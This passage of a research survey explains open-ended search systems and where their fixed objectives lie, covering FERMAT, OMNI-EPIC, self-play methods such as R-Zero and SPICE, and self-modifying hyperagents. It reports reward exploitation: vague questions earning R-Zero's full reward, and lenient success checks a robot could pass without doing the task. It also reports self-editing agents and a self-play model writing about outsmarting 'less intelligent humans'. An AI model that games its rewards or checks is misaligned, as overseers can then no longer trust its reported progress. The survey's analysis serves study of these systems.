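People chose everything in the table, and none of the systems can change it. The input limits which differences a system can learn. AURORA's camera takes one picture at the end of each trial, so retraining can't help it distinguish scurrying from creeping if the six-legged robot ends in the same spot and pose. The size of the network also matters. In DeLeNoX's last three rounds, newly trained features stopped giving their highest diversity scores to the next round's ships, possibly because 64 features were too few for such complicated shapes.

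All three systems also keep the reconstruction loss, which comes closest to a hidden objective because people can use it to predict what a system will overlook. Leaving a 40-pixel wing out of the code can produce a loss 40 times as large as leaving out a one-pixel antenna, so the network will tend to learn about wings first, even if players care more about antennas. A programmer who picks a descriptor by hand has the same kind of influence, but usually knows which differences they have chosen.

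### Descriptors evolved for a purpose

Instead of hoping that a compressed code will be useful, a designer can score the descriptors themselves. Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020), in *Learning behaviour-performance maps with meta-evolution*, wanted a six-legged robot to have a varied stock of gaits, so that it could find one that still worked after damage to a leg. They listed 15 features by hand, such as how long each foot touched the ground, and let evolution mix them into a descriptor of three numbers:

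$$\beta = W b$$

Here b holds the 15 features and W holds the 45 weights. Each number in β is a weighted average. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on feature values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 would give 0.475.

Each set of weights W produces its own archive, a grid that keeps the fastest gait in each cell. The archive's score is the average distance a sample of those gaits covers when the simulation damages one leg at a time, in two ways. Evolution then favours the weights whose archives score best. The evolved descriptors produced gaits that performed well with and without damage, compared with descriptors chosen by hand.

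This method also keeps a better record of past solutions than AURORA does. It stores the last 500,000 gaits in a database, including those the current archives have no room for, and fills each new archive from there, so a gait discarded under one descriptor can return under another. The database still overwrites old gaits eventually, and *On the use of feature-maps and parameter control for improved quality-diversity meta-evolution* (2021) introduced a version intended to preserve the diverse and high-performing ones.

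The higher-level score greatly affected diversity. In *Quality-Diversity Meta-Evolution* (Bossens and Tarapore, 2021), the robot's archives shrank to about 100 gaits, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 for AURORA and for a method with a fixed descriptor. The average gait covered 6 to 8 metres on undamaged legs, compared with 2 metres for AURORA and 5 for the fixed method.

Averaging helps to explain this. Suppose three gaits cover 8, 7 and 3 metres. If a descriptor puts the first and last in the same cell, the archive loses the slow one, and the average rises from 6 to 7.5 although no gait has improved. A score based on total distance would fall from 18 to 15. Bossens and Tarapore used totals in a separate test on a mathematical function, and those archives grew to about 10,000 solutions. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but one could have guessed from the two scores which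 archives would be larger.

When Bossens and Tarapore introduced damage or obstacles that the search had not encountered, a robot with a small archive needed only a few trials to find a gait close to the best in that archive. The larger archives sometimes contained a better gait, which a robot with time to try everything could find. Someone had to decide that quick recovery mattered more than finding the best gait, and the score implemented that decision by changing what counted as different.

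### Later work

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, moved the loop from simulation to a real four-legged robot. Their system, URSA, learned from five hours of walking. It compressed joint angles and body height into two numbers and kept 4,096 examples spread as widely as possible. In simulation, its gaits covered four times as wide a range of joint angles as the gaits of two other methods. URSA recovered best from 5 of 9 kinds of simulated damage and 3 of 5 kinds of real damage, though the real tests included only two runs of each method. When an entire leg failed in simulation, another method with only eight good gaits did better.

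*Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022), itself a successor to DeLeNoX, reports that other researchers have used versions of DeLeNoX's loop for Super Mario levels and for playing Doom. In a separate test of AURORA, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that replacing a hand-coded descriptor with a learned one reduced performance only slightly.

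The choice of input remains a problem. Grillotti and Cully (2022), in *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories*, gave AURORA a simulated robot's complete state throughout each trial, and it found varied ways of using the legs and even half-rolls. URSA's designers selected the inputs instead, and report that its performance depends critically on that selection. They expect that leaving out the joints of the rear legs would reduce the variety in how the robot used them and worsen its recovery when one of those legs broke. They also say it is hard to predict which inputs a robot will need.

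## FERMAT: evolving a measure of interesting mathematics

Bossens and colleagues used evolution to choose a robot's descriptors, based on how well the resulting gaits coped with damage. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses evolution to produce an entire interestingness criterion, written as a short Python program. The paper introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a search develops a mathematical theory, and EvoAbstract, an evolutionary algorithm that produces the criterion guiding the search.

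A theory in FERMAT is a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links from each item to those it helped to create. The search starts with a few definitions. It has nine rules for making new definitions, four rules for making conjectures, and a standard theorem prover, Z3. One of the definition rules repeats an operation, which turns "add one" into addition and addition into multiplication. Another sets two inputs equal, which turns multiplication into squaring.

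Most combinations of these rules are dull, so the search consults its criterion at every step:

1. Score every definition in the graph, and pick several at random, favouring high scores.
2. List the ways of applying the rules to these definitions, and try out a random sample.
3. Score each item that would result, and add one to the graph, again favouring high scores.

AM made such choices with heuristics that Lenat wrote by hand. In EvoAbstract, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) writes the criterion as a program, using ready-made functions that return facts about an item, such as how many steps it took to build or how many examples it has. EvoAbstract keeps four populations of these programs. In each of 64 rounds, it shows the model some high-scoring programs from one population and prompts it to write a better one. Each new program then guides 16 searches, which determine its score. Every eight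 rounds, the model picks useful pieces of code from the best programs and saves them in a library for later programs to use. Without the library, the method is nearly the same as FunSearch, an earlier algorithm that evolves programs with a language model.

### Two levels of reward

Each search has an inner reward and an outer one. The inner reward for creating an item m is I(m, S), the score that the criterion I gives it in the current theory S. The outer reward is 1 if the item is on a fixed list of known mathematics, ℰ, and 0 otherwise:

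$$R_{\mathcal{E}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \in \mathcal{E} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

EvoAbstract looks for the criterion that earns the most outer reward:

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_I}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\mathcal{E}}(S_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here π_I is the search guided by I, τ is one run of that search, aₜ is the step it takes at time t, and γ is again a discount factor.

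This arrangement prevents the simplest kind of self-serving revision, which is to make the criterion more lenient, because a program's own scores don't count towards its success. If one program scores every concept near 1 and leads to 7 listed items per search, while another gives low scores throughout and leads to 8, EvoAbstract ranks the second higher.

The regress therefore ends in the list. The list for number theory has 180 items, most of them from an introductory textbook. They range from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The list for the finite field with 27 elements, a small number system with its own addition and multiplication, has 67 items. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes FERMAT's rewards as based on "reproducing a given set of goals". The list also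 counts as an objective by the test of prediction. Someone who had read it could predict that a criterion leading to prime numbers would usually beat one that never reached them, without reading either program.

The time limit also favours criteria that avoid hard conjectures, even interesting ones. Each search lasts 60 seconds, and Z3 can spend 2 seconds on a conjecture before giving up, so 30 such failures use up a whole search.

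### Scores from three starting points

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried three sets of initial definitions. The successor start has only zero, "add one" and equality. The arithmetic start includes addition, multiplication and divisibility, and the third start has the basic elements of the finite field. The table gives the average number of listed items per search, with standard deviations in brackets. For the two evolutionary methods, the figures are averages over the best program from each of four runs.

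| Criterion | Arithmetic start | Successor start | Finite-field start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.44 (2.23) | 4.68 (2.25) | 2.33 (1.20) |
| Novelty | 5.14 (2.83) | 4.50 (2.39) | 2.26 (1.47) |
| Comprehensibility | 8.55 (3.22) | 8.23 (2.84) | 5.38 (1.89) |
| GPT-4o, average program | 6.46 (1.98) | 5.26 (1.11) | 2.36 (0.40) |
| GPT-4o, best program | 9.45 (3.44) | 8.21 (4.09) | 3.50 (1.87) |
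| FunSearch | 22.41 (2.68) | 10.23 (1.70) | 11.34 (4.09) |
| EvoAbstract | 23.98 (10.50) | 9.62 (2.97) | 9.82 (4.83) |

Comprehensibility, the best of the hand-written measures, is 1 divided by the number of steps used to build a concept. Novelty did about as badly as random choice, but this may not be a fair test, because the formula in the paper gives a concept a higher score when more concepts have the same examples, which is the opposite of novelty.

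Starting from arithmetic, both evolutionary methods found more than two and a half times as many listed items as comprehensibility did. Most of this gain probably came from repeatedly selecting programs by how many listed items they found. When Tsoukalas and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o, a larger model, for programs to identify what mathematicians find interesting, the best of 64 did only slightly better than comprehensibility.

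There is little evidence that the library of saved code helped. EvoAbstract led by 1.57 items from the arithmetic start, far less than the standard deviation of 10.50 over four runs, and FunSearch did better from the other two starts. EvoAbstract improved faster at first but then stalled. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this "lock-in": with the saved code available, the language model had difficulty writing programs different enough to keep raising the score.

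The searches did find important ideas. From the successor start, they reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors, and from the arithmetic start, they reached powers and primes. The 24 listed items may represent fewer than 24 ideas, because the list deliberately includes several versions of some concepts. For instance, a search can define even numbers as those divisible by two or those that are twice another number. By the time a search found the primes, its graph was so large that useful steps involving them were hard to find among the rest.

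### What the evolved programs measure

EvoAbstract's best program for the successor start is a weighted sum of ten scores. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to influence:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{ancestors} + \text{descendants}}{1 + \text{concepts} + \text{conjectures}}$$

In a graph with 99 concepts and conjectures, a definition with 2 ancestors and 28 descendants has an influence of 0.3, while a new definition with 4 ancestors and no descendants has an influence of 0.04. The search therefore tends to keep building on the same definitions, much as the program that compared drawings by size kept reinforcing its first choice.

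Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the best criteria overrated equality, which is useful early on, and so produced theories full of redundant or vacuous statements. This may be partly because equality is in the graph from the start and can gain descendants immediately.

Another of the ten scores is called "uniqueness". It counts the examples of a concept that are not also non-examples, then divides by one more than the number of examples. Since no example can also be a non-example, a concept with 9 examples scores 0.9, no matter how many other concepts share them. The language model chose the name, which, like Lenat's "numbers", makes the program look cleverer than it is.

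The program also multiplies the scores of concepts by 1.3 and those of conjectures by 1.2, and leaves those of theorems unchanged. The time spent on slow proofs could explain this preference, but so could the list, because there are fewer ways to state a listed conjecture correctly than to define a listed concept.

### Rewards chosen for an outer purpose

FERMAT fits a general theory of where rewards come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which evolution or a designer judges it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function for an agent A as

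$$r_A^{*} = \arg\max_{r_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r_A),E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where E is an environment drawn from a distribution P, h is the history of the agent's life there, and F is the fitness of that history. In FERMAT, r is the interestingness criterion and F is the discounted count of listed items.

An agent could use fitness as its reward. The optimal reward can't do worse than fitness, which is one of the candidates, and can do better if the agent has limited time to learn. Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated animal on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each moment that it was not hungry. Drinking didn't directly raise fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best reward based only on hunger also penalised thirst. The best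 penalty was small (0.04) because rewards that made quenching thirst too attractive left the animal too little time to eat.

In a second experiment, the food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function made opening a box rewarding in itself. Animals with this reward played with the empty boxes and were ready when the food arrived.

An observer who saw only the first half of such a life might think the animal was curious and had no further goal. The observer would be right about the animal's reward but would miss why it had that reward. This is a clear example of the hidden objective that critics of open-ended search describe. But the reward does more than restate the fitness function, which only counts meals, so nobody could work out the right penalty for thirst from it. FERMAT's outer reward leaves a similar gap, because it gives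 no guidance between one listed item and the next.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) adds that designers have limits too, and may write down a reward that differs from what they want. It therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. In FERMAT, the list would then be a sample of what mathematicians value, but EvoAbstract treats it as complete.

### Whether rediscovery can validate taste

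The best argument for testing a criterion on old mathematics is that people already know which ideas turned out to matter. A criterion that would have picked out most of those ideas early on is probably a good one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* takes the concepts found by such systems as proof of principle that mathematical discovery can be automated.

Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved criteria separately for each starting point and scored them against the same list of concepts that had guided their evolution, so the scores are weaker evidence that the criteria can identify interesting mathematics. A stricter test would hide half the list until the end, or use a criterion evolved in number theory to explore finite fields. The programs can also check a concept's examples, so one could reward any concept whose examples begin 2, 3, 5, 7. The programs printed in the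 paper don't do this, but selection would favour one that did.

The outer reward also gives zero to every unlisted item, however important. Suppose one search finds 24 listed items, and another finds 20 listed items plus a new concept as important as the primes. EvoAbstract gives the first search's criterion the higher score. Rediscovery can show that a criterion avoids a lot of rubbish, but evolution on this list also selects against criteria that take search time away from known mathematics.

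### Learning from what mathematicians single out

A designer could instead learn the general features of what people select, which might also apply to unlisted items. *What makes a theorem interesting?*, by Silvère Gangloff, tests this on 237,115 theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof-checking language Lean. It uses three records of people's choices: 3,205 theorems that contributors marked as main results, theorems on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 theorems that the documentation refers to by a name.

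For each theorem x, Gangloff computed a profile φ(x) of features, such as the length of its statement and proof and the number of subfields the proof draws on. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's subfield. A statistical model then found the weights w_c that best separated the theorems a group c had selected from the others:

$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\varphi_k(x)$$

If a group's weights were 0.5 for the depth of the chain of earlier results and 0.3 for the ratio of proof length to statement length, a theorem at the 90th percentile for depth and the 40th for the ratio would score 0.57. The table shows how often each method ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield, where guessing would give 0.5.

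| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the full profile, and adding later use to the profile made almost no difference. When the judge also saw the proof, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and list as landmarks.

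The three groups had similar tastes. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each. These weights favoured theorems whose proofs were long relative to their statements and drew on a deep chain of results from several subfields. Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve the predictions. This makes FERMAT's reliance on one textbook a little less worrying, since taste in number theory may not be very different from taste elsewhere. But all these groups belong to the same mathematical culture, so their agreement doesn't show that someone outside it would share their tastes.

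The method was weaker on ordinary papers. In 20,144 of them, Gangloff tried to predict which results the authors would state in the introduction. Features of the statement scored 0.529, barely better than chance, while features of the proof scored 0.626 and the judge scored 0.669. In another test, the profile ranked theorems that people later added to Mathlib's lists at a median of the 87th to 89th percentile. Most of these were classics not yet on the lists, so this is better evidence about curation than about new mathematics.

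Gangloff understates the human contribution to FERMAT by grouping it with systems that learn interestingness from their own exploration, independently of what people select. People chose every item on FERMAT's list. FERMAT rewards finding those items, whereas Gangloff's weights can rate a theorem that nobody has seen before. *Towards Learning a Metric for Mathematical Interestingness* (Verma, 2026) describes ongoing work that uses the links between entries in ProofWiki, an online collection of theorems and definitions. Both approaches use human records as an anchor, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does by tying its evaluators to human labels.

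### Judging a concept before anyone uses it

FERMAT mostly has to choose among definitions, and here Gangloff's results are much less encouraging. Of 43,306 definitions in Mathlib, contributors had marked 2,735 as main ones. Features known when someone writes a definition scored only 0.609 at picking these out, compared with 0.677 for later use and 0.549 for the judge. Weights learned from theorems scored 0.522. The form of a definition also barely helped predict how much people would use it later. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for their content but value definitions for what they make possible.

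An exploring program also has to choose among close variants of the same idea. Gangloff had a language model write duller versions of 1,467 selected theorems, and kept the versions that an automated prover could prove. Using only features that didn't reveal which version was the original, the profile ranked the original first 33% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice. Most of this small advantage came from detecting how the language model had altered the theorems.

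Gangloff suggests that a program could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. FERMAT can already do this to some extent, because a criterion that rewards influence will raise a definition's score as its descendants accumulate. But a definition's use in FERMAT depends on the criterion's own scores, whereas in Mathlib it depends on people wanting to prove something with the definition. This is how equality could remain highly rated in FERMAT while producing little of value.

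## OMNI-EPIC and self-play: systems that write their own tasks

FERMAT used a language model to write measures of interestingness and a list of known mathematics to choose the best one. In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues instead used a language model's judgements directly, to filter a simple number called learning progress, which is how much an agent's success rate at a task has recently changed. Learning progress steers the agent away from tasks it always fails or has already mastered. But it can't identify dull tasks, because an agent that is getting better at collecting one piece of wood is usually also getting better at collecting seven.

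They tried this in their simplified Minecraft, in a simulated kitchen, and in a grid world with 1,364 tasks, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

| How the program chose tasks | Minecraft, worthwhile tasks (of 15) | Minecraft, worthwhile and dull tasks | Grid world | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
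| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a filter that had the right answers built in, the agent did hardly any better. But in the Minecraft test, those answers came from a simple rule that repeating a task with a different number is dull. The model could clearly recognise redundancy, which is only a small part of taste. The kitchen result is even weaker evidence of taste, because the language model, GPT-4, invented the tasks and could suggest one as simple as picking up a knife, whereas the other two methods drew random strings of up to ten conditions, most of them too hard.

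### One cycle of OMNI-EPIC

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could only combine conditions on objects that were already there. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models write each task as a Python program, including the simulated world and the test for success. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can move, turn and jump. The system repeats the following cycle:

1. Propose a task. The program picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task in English. In one run, the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and Claude proposed a bridge with both.
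2. Write the code. Claude writes the world, a reward function to guide training, and a separate function that checks whether the robot has succeeded. If the code doesn't run, Claude gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. Judge the task. GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The program discards any task that GPT-4o rejects.
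4. Train the robot. It practises for two million time steps, which takes about an hour, starting from what it learned on the most similar solved task. For the new bridge, this was the one with moving segments.
5. Check the result. If the success function returns true, as it did for the new bridge, the task enters the archive as solved. Otherwise a language model revises the task and the robot tries again. If it still fails, the task enters the archive as a failure.

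In this run, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and GPT-4o rejected 1. The failures helped guide later tasks; for example, after the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, Claude stopped including pushing in tasks about crossing platforms. In other runs, Faldor and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. The robot learned 7 tasks when Claude's prompt included no failures, 5 when it included random examples instead of similar ones, and none when it omitted the request for learnable tasks.

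A longer run produced 200 tasks on the assumption that the robot could solve them all. It began with three tasks that had no moving objects, and later tasks included robot football, a search for a person in a two-storey building, and a construction site with a moving bulldozer. To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues used a text model to place every task on a grid and counted the occupied cells. Over three runs, the full system filled significantly more cells than either a version without the archive or one that didn't ask for interesting tasks.

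Their other measure counts the tasks that the robot solved and that a language model found interesting. The full system also scored highest on this measure, but a language model had already filtered its tasks for interest, and the final count excluded none of the tasks the robot had learned. The grid is better evidence, but it only shows that the tasks were varied.

### What changes and what stays the same

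The archive, tasks, reward functions, success checks and robot's skills change during a run. The weights of Claude and GPT-4o stay the same, as do the simulator, the prompts, and the text model that measures similarity.

GPT-4o's prompt says that a task can count as interesting if it meets any one of several criteria: being novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy, or useful. This may be why GPT-4o rejected so few tasks. Claude's prompt suggests drawing on video games and forbids mazes, the setting of novelty search's best-known success. Someone who had read both prompts could predict many game-like obstacle courses and no mazes, so by the test of prediction the prompts contain an objective, though a loose one written in plain English. The same prompt can also lead to different judgments as the archive grows, since a bridge that is new among ten tasks may be redundant among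 a hundred.

The success checks are less reliable than the fixed parts. Faldor and colleagues showed 50 people videos of the robot, and the viewers' verdicts agreed with the automatic checks 72.7% of the time. In the construction site task, for example, the robot is supposed to pick up 15 pieces of debris and put each in the correct bin, although Claude's prompt had ruled out tasks that involve picking things up. In the code, the bins are solid blocks, and a piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it and as placed once the piece touches the right block. The robot could therefore pass the check by pushing the debris against the bins and returning to its starting point.

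A task with a lenient check is more likely to enter the archive as solved, and Claude may then write new tasks that build on a skill the robot doesn't have. If this became common, it would be drift more than self-serving revision, because Claude receives no reward when the robot succeeds.

### Taste learned from text as an anchor

Zhang and colleagues argue that people constantly write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing has learned a standard that nobody could write as a formula. This standard stays fixed in OMNI-EPIC because nothing the system does can alter GPT-4o's weights. Faldor and colleagues add that the judge might identify interesting things unlike any in its training data, because it compares each task with a growing archive, but they leave this for future research.

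Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and they suggest correcting it with new human ratings as often as necessary. For example, if someone trained a task generator to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting, those ratings might stop being a good guide to what is interesting. OMNI-EPIC does little optimisation of this kind, because Claude isn't trained to produce tasks that GPT-4o rates as interesting.

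A more serious objection is that the anchor fixes a single taste, averaged over many writers, when training ended. OMNI-EPIC strengthens the averaging by setting both models to give their most probable answer every time, so most of the variety has to come from the random choice of examples. On Picbreeder, one visitor could evolve a car from a picture that had bored another, but OMNI-EPIC has only one judge, and the tasks it rejects are lost.

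Using several models as judges would help only if their tastes differed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the best-known evidence that they don't differ. That evidence came from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, with time as a river or as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%. Many other images appeared less often.

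Rivers came up often, but Schaeffer and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The earlier paper had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also scored that high. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. And because the earlier paper collected no answers from people, nobody knows whether a group of people would have mentioned rivers less often. They conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out a hivemind.

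OMNI-EPIC already prompts for variety by showing Claude earlier tasks and asking for something new. What models write is also only indirect evidence of their taste, since a model that usually writes river metaphors might still prefer a fresher one when it sees it. A more direct reason to doubt their taste is that Gangloff's language-model judge was weak at judging definitions. Tasks in an open-ended search are often more like definitions than theorems, because much of their value lies in the later tasks they make possible.

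### Paying a model to pose good problems

In OMNI-EPIC, Claude's weights don't change when its tasks turn out well or badly. In self-play, a model practises on problems that it or a partner has posed, and designers can train the task generator as well as the solver. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model in both roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from several examples of its inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer. People supplied only one problem, a program that returns its input unchanged.

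If the solver gets a problem right in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for problems that the solver almost always fails.

The method raised a small model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 39.8 to 46.8. Training the proposer added only 1.4 points of this gain, since the score was 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver. The score was 43.8 when they trained both roles but did not show the proposer earlier problems. A later method, *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), leaves the task generator untrained.

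Python makes Absolute Zero's answers trustworthy but limits it to problems that a program can check. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops this limit by using the solver's most common answer as the correct one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the reward for R-Zero's task generator, the challenger, as

$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

where p is the share of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. The reward is highest when exactly half of them agree.

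Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the solver answers 15 four times, 12 three times and 20 once. The challenger gets the full reward of 1, and the solver then trains on 15 as the correct answer. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's answers fell from 79% to 63%, and that its performance began to decline after three or four rounds.

This could happen even if the challenger worked perfectly, because the majority answer is less likely to be right on harder problems. The problems do seem to get harder. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a system built on R-Zero's code, the solver's accuracy drops sharply with each new batch. But a vague question can split the vote as evenly as a hard one. "How many large lakes are there in Canada?" might earn the full reward, although practising on it would teach the solver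 nothing. The challenger would then raise its score without writing better problems, much as in self-serving revision, but by exploiting the formula rather than changing it.

### Why SPICE uses documents

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without outside information declines. Models train on their own mistakes, which compound, and a challenger with no more information than the solver has trouble producing unexpected questions. In SPICE, one model again plays both roles, but the challenger is given a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. It writes a question whose answer is in the passage, and the solver has to answer without access to the passage.

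The challenger's reward depends on the variance V of the solver's marks, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(V - 0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

V reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the attempts are right. The challenger loses 0.1 for a badly formed question. The table compares the three rewards for eight attempts at a valid problem. The first column is the number of right answers, except for R-Zero, where it is the number of answers that agree with the most common one.

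| Answers out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Impossible | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

SPICE's questions became harder during training. Given a passage about the solar system, an early challenger generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. A later challenger generated a question about a fictional alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse, with the star's distance as the answer. Liu and colleagues tested later challengers against an unchanged solver, whose success rate fell from 55% to 35%. Later solvers improved from 55% to 85% on questions from an unchanged challenger.

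A falling success rate could also mean that more of the challenger's own answers were wrong. Documents make this less likely but don't prevent it. The passage gave the Sun's distance from Earth, but the challenger made up the alien moon's orbit, and the program checks only whether the solver's answer matches the challenger's. In this case the challenger's answer was correct to within about 0.1%.

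On a small model, SPICE reached an average benchmark score of 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. In a separate comparison, the full method scored 44.9, while R-Zero scored 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. SPICE also outperformed a version that used a much larger, untrained model to pose the questions and scored 43.0. Training the task generator helped SPICE more than it helped Absolute Zero, perhaps because the documents give SPICE's generator more material to draw on.

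### Where the fixed objective sits

None of these self-play systems can change its reward formula. The problems that earn a high reward still change over time, because a question that splits the solver's answers today may be trivial after more training. But someone who knows the formula and the solver's present abilities can predict roughly how hard the next problems will be. Each formula is therefore an objective by the test of prediction, and a more precise one than OMNI-EPIC's prompts.

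The formula doesn't determine what the problems are about. In Absolute Zero, this depends more on which problem types the designers chose. Removing the problems that ask for a program lowered the overall score by 3 points, about twice as much as not training the proposer. In SPICE, the subject comes largely from the documents. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general ones. R-Zero has neither Python nor documents, so its subject matter has to come from what the model already knows, and it treats the majority answer as correct. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver.

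The reward formulas also don't measure whether a task is interesting. SPICE's challenger would earn the full reward for questions about slightly different arrangements of silverware as long as the solver got half of them right. Absolute Zero reduces this risk by asking the proposer for problems unlike the earlier ones it sees, and SPICE does so by drawing a new passage for each question. Both methods encourage variety without assessing whether a problem is worth solving. In Absolute Zero, Python doesn't assess the solver's reasoning either. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one model trained this way wrote about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" while working on a problem, and they say such systems still need human oversight.

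## Hyperagents: editing the search but not the score

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its language model fixed and has an agent rewrite the program around it, whereas self-play changes a model's weights and keeps the training program fixed. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system started with one coding agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from its archive. That agent studied the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote the code. The new version then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so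 a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

This method works because the agent's job and its self-modification are both programming, so getting better at one helps with the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not get better at rewriting itself. The method also relies on a hand-written procedure for turning test logs into a proposed improvement, which the agents can't change. *Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, makes that procedure editable too.

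### What a hyperagent can edit

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does some job, such as grading solutions to maths problems, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first prompt is little more than an instruction to "modify any part of the codebase". An appendix lists what this covers:

| Part of the system | Can the agents change it? |
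|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and error handling | Yes |
| Memory and records of past results | Yes |
| Number and order of calls to the language model | Yes, within a time limit |
| The meta agent, which writes the changes | Yes |
| Rule for picking parents from the archive | Only in one experiment |
| The language model itself | No |
| Tasks and evaluator | No |
| Number of rounds | No |

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes systems of this kind as "fully open-ended" because the procedure for making changes is itself editable. According to its appendix, however, every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and hyperagents move this boundary outward. This is what we would expect from the regress argument.

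Moving the boundary seems to have helped. In the main experiment, hyperagents predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 rounds, their median accuracy on unseen papers was 71%, compared with 59% for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first hyperagent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the later improvement came from learning the right format.

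A further test gives better evidence that the meta agents had improved. The researchers froze meta agents that had developed on these two jobs and had them write graders for Olympiad maths solutions. Within 50 rounds, the graders' median accuracy rose from 0 to 62%. The original meta agent made no progress in the median run over the same number of rounds. The developed meta agents had acquired general methods, such as recording how each version performed and keeping notes on why a change had failed.

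### Choosing what to build on

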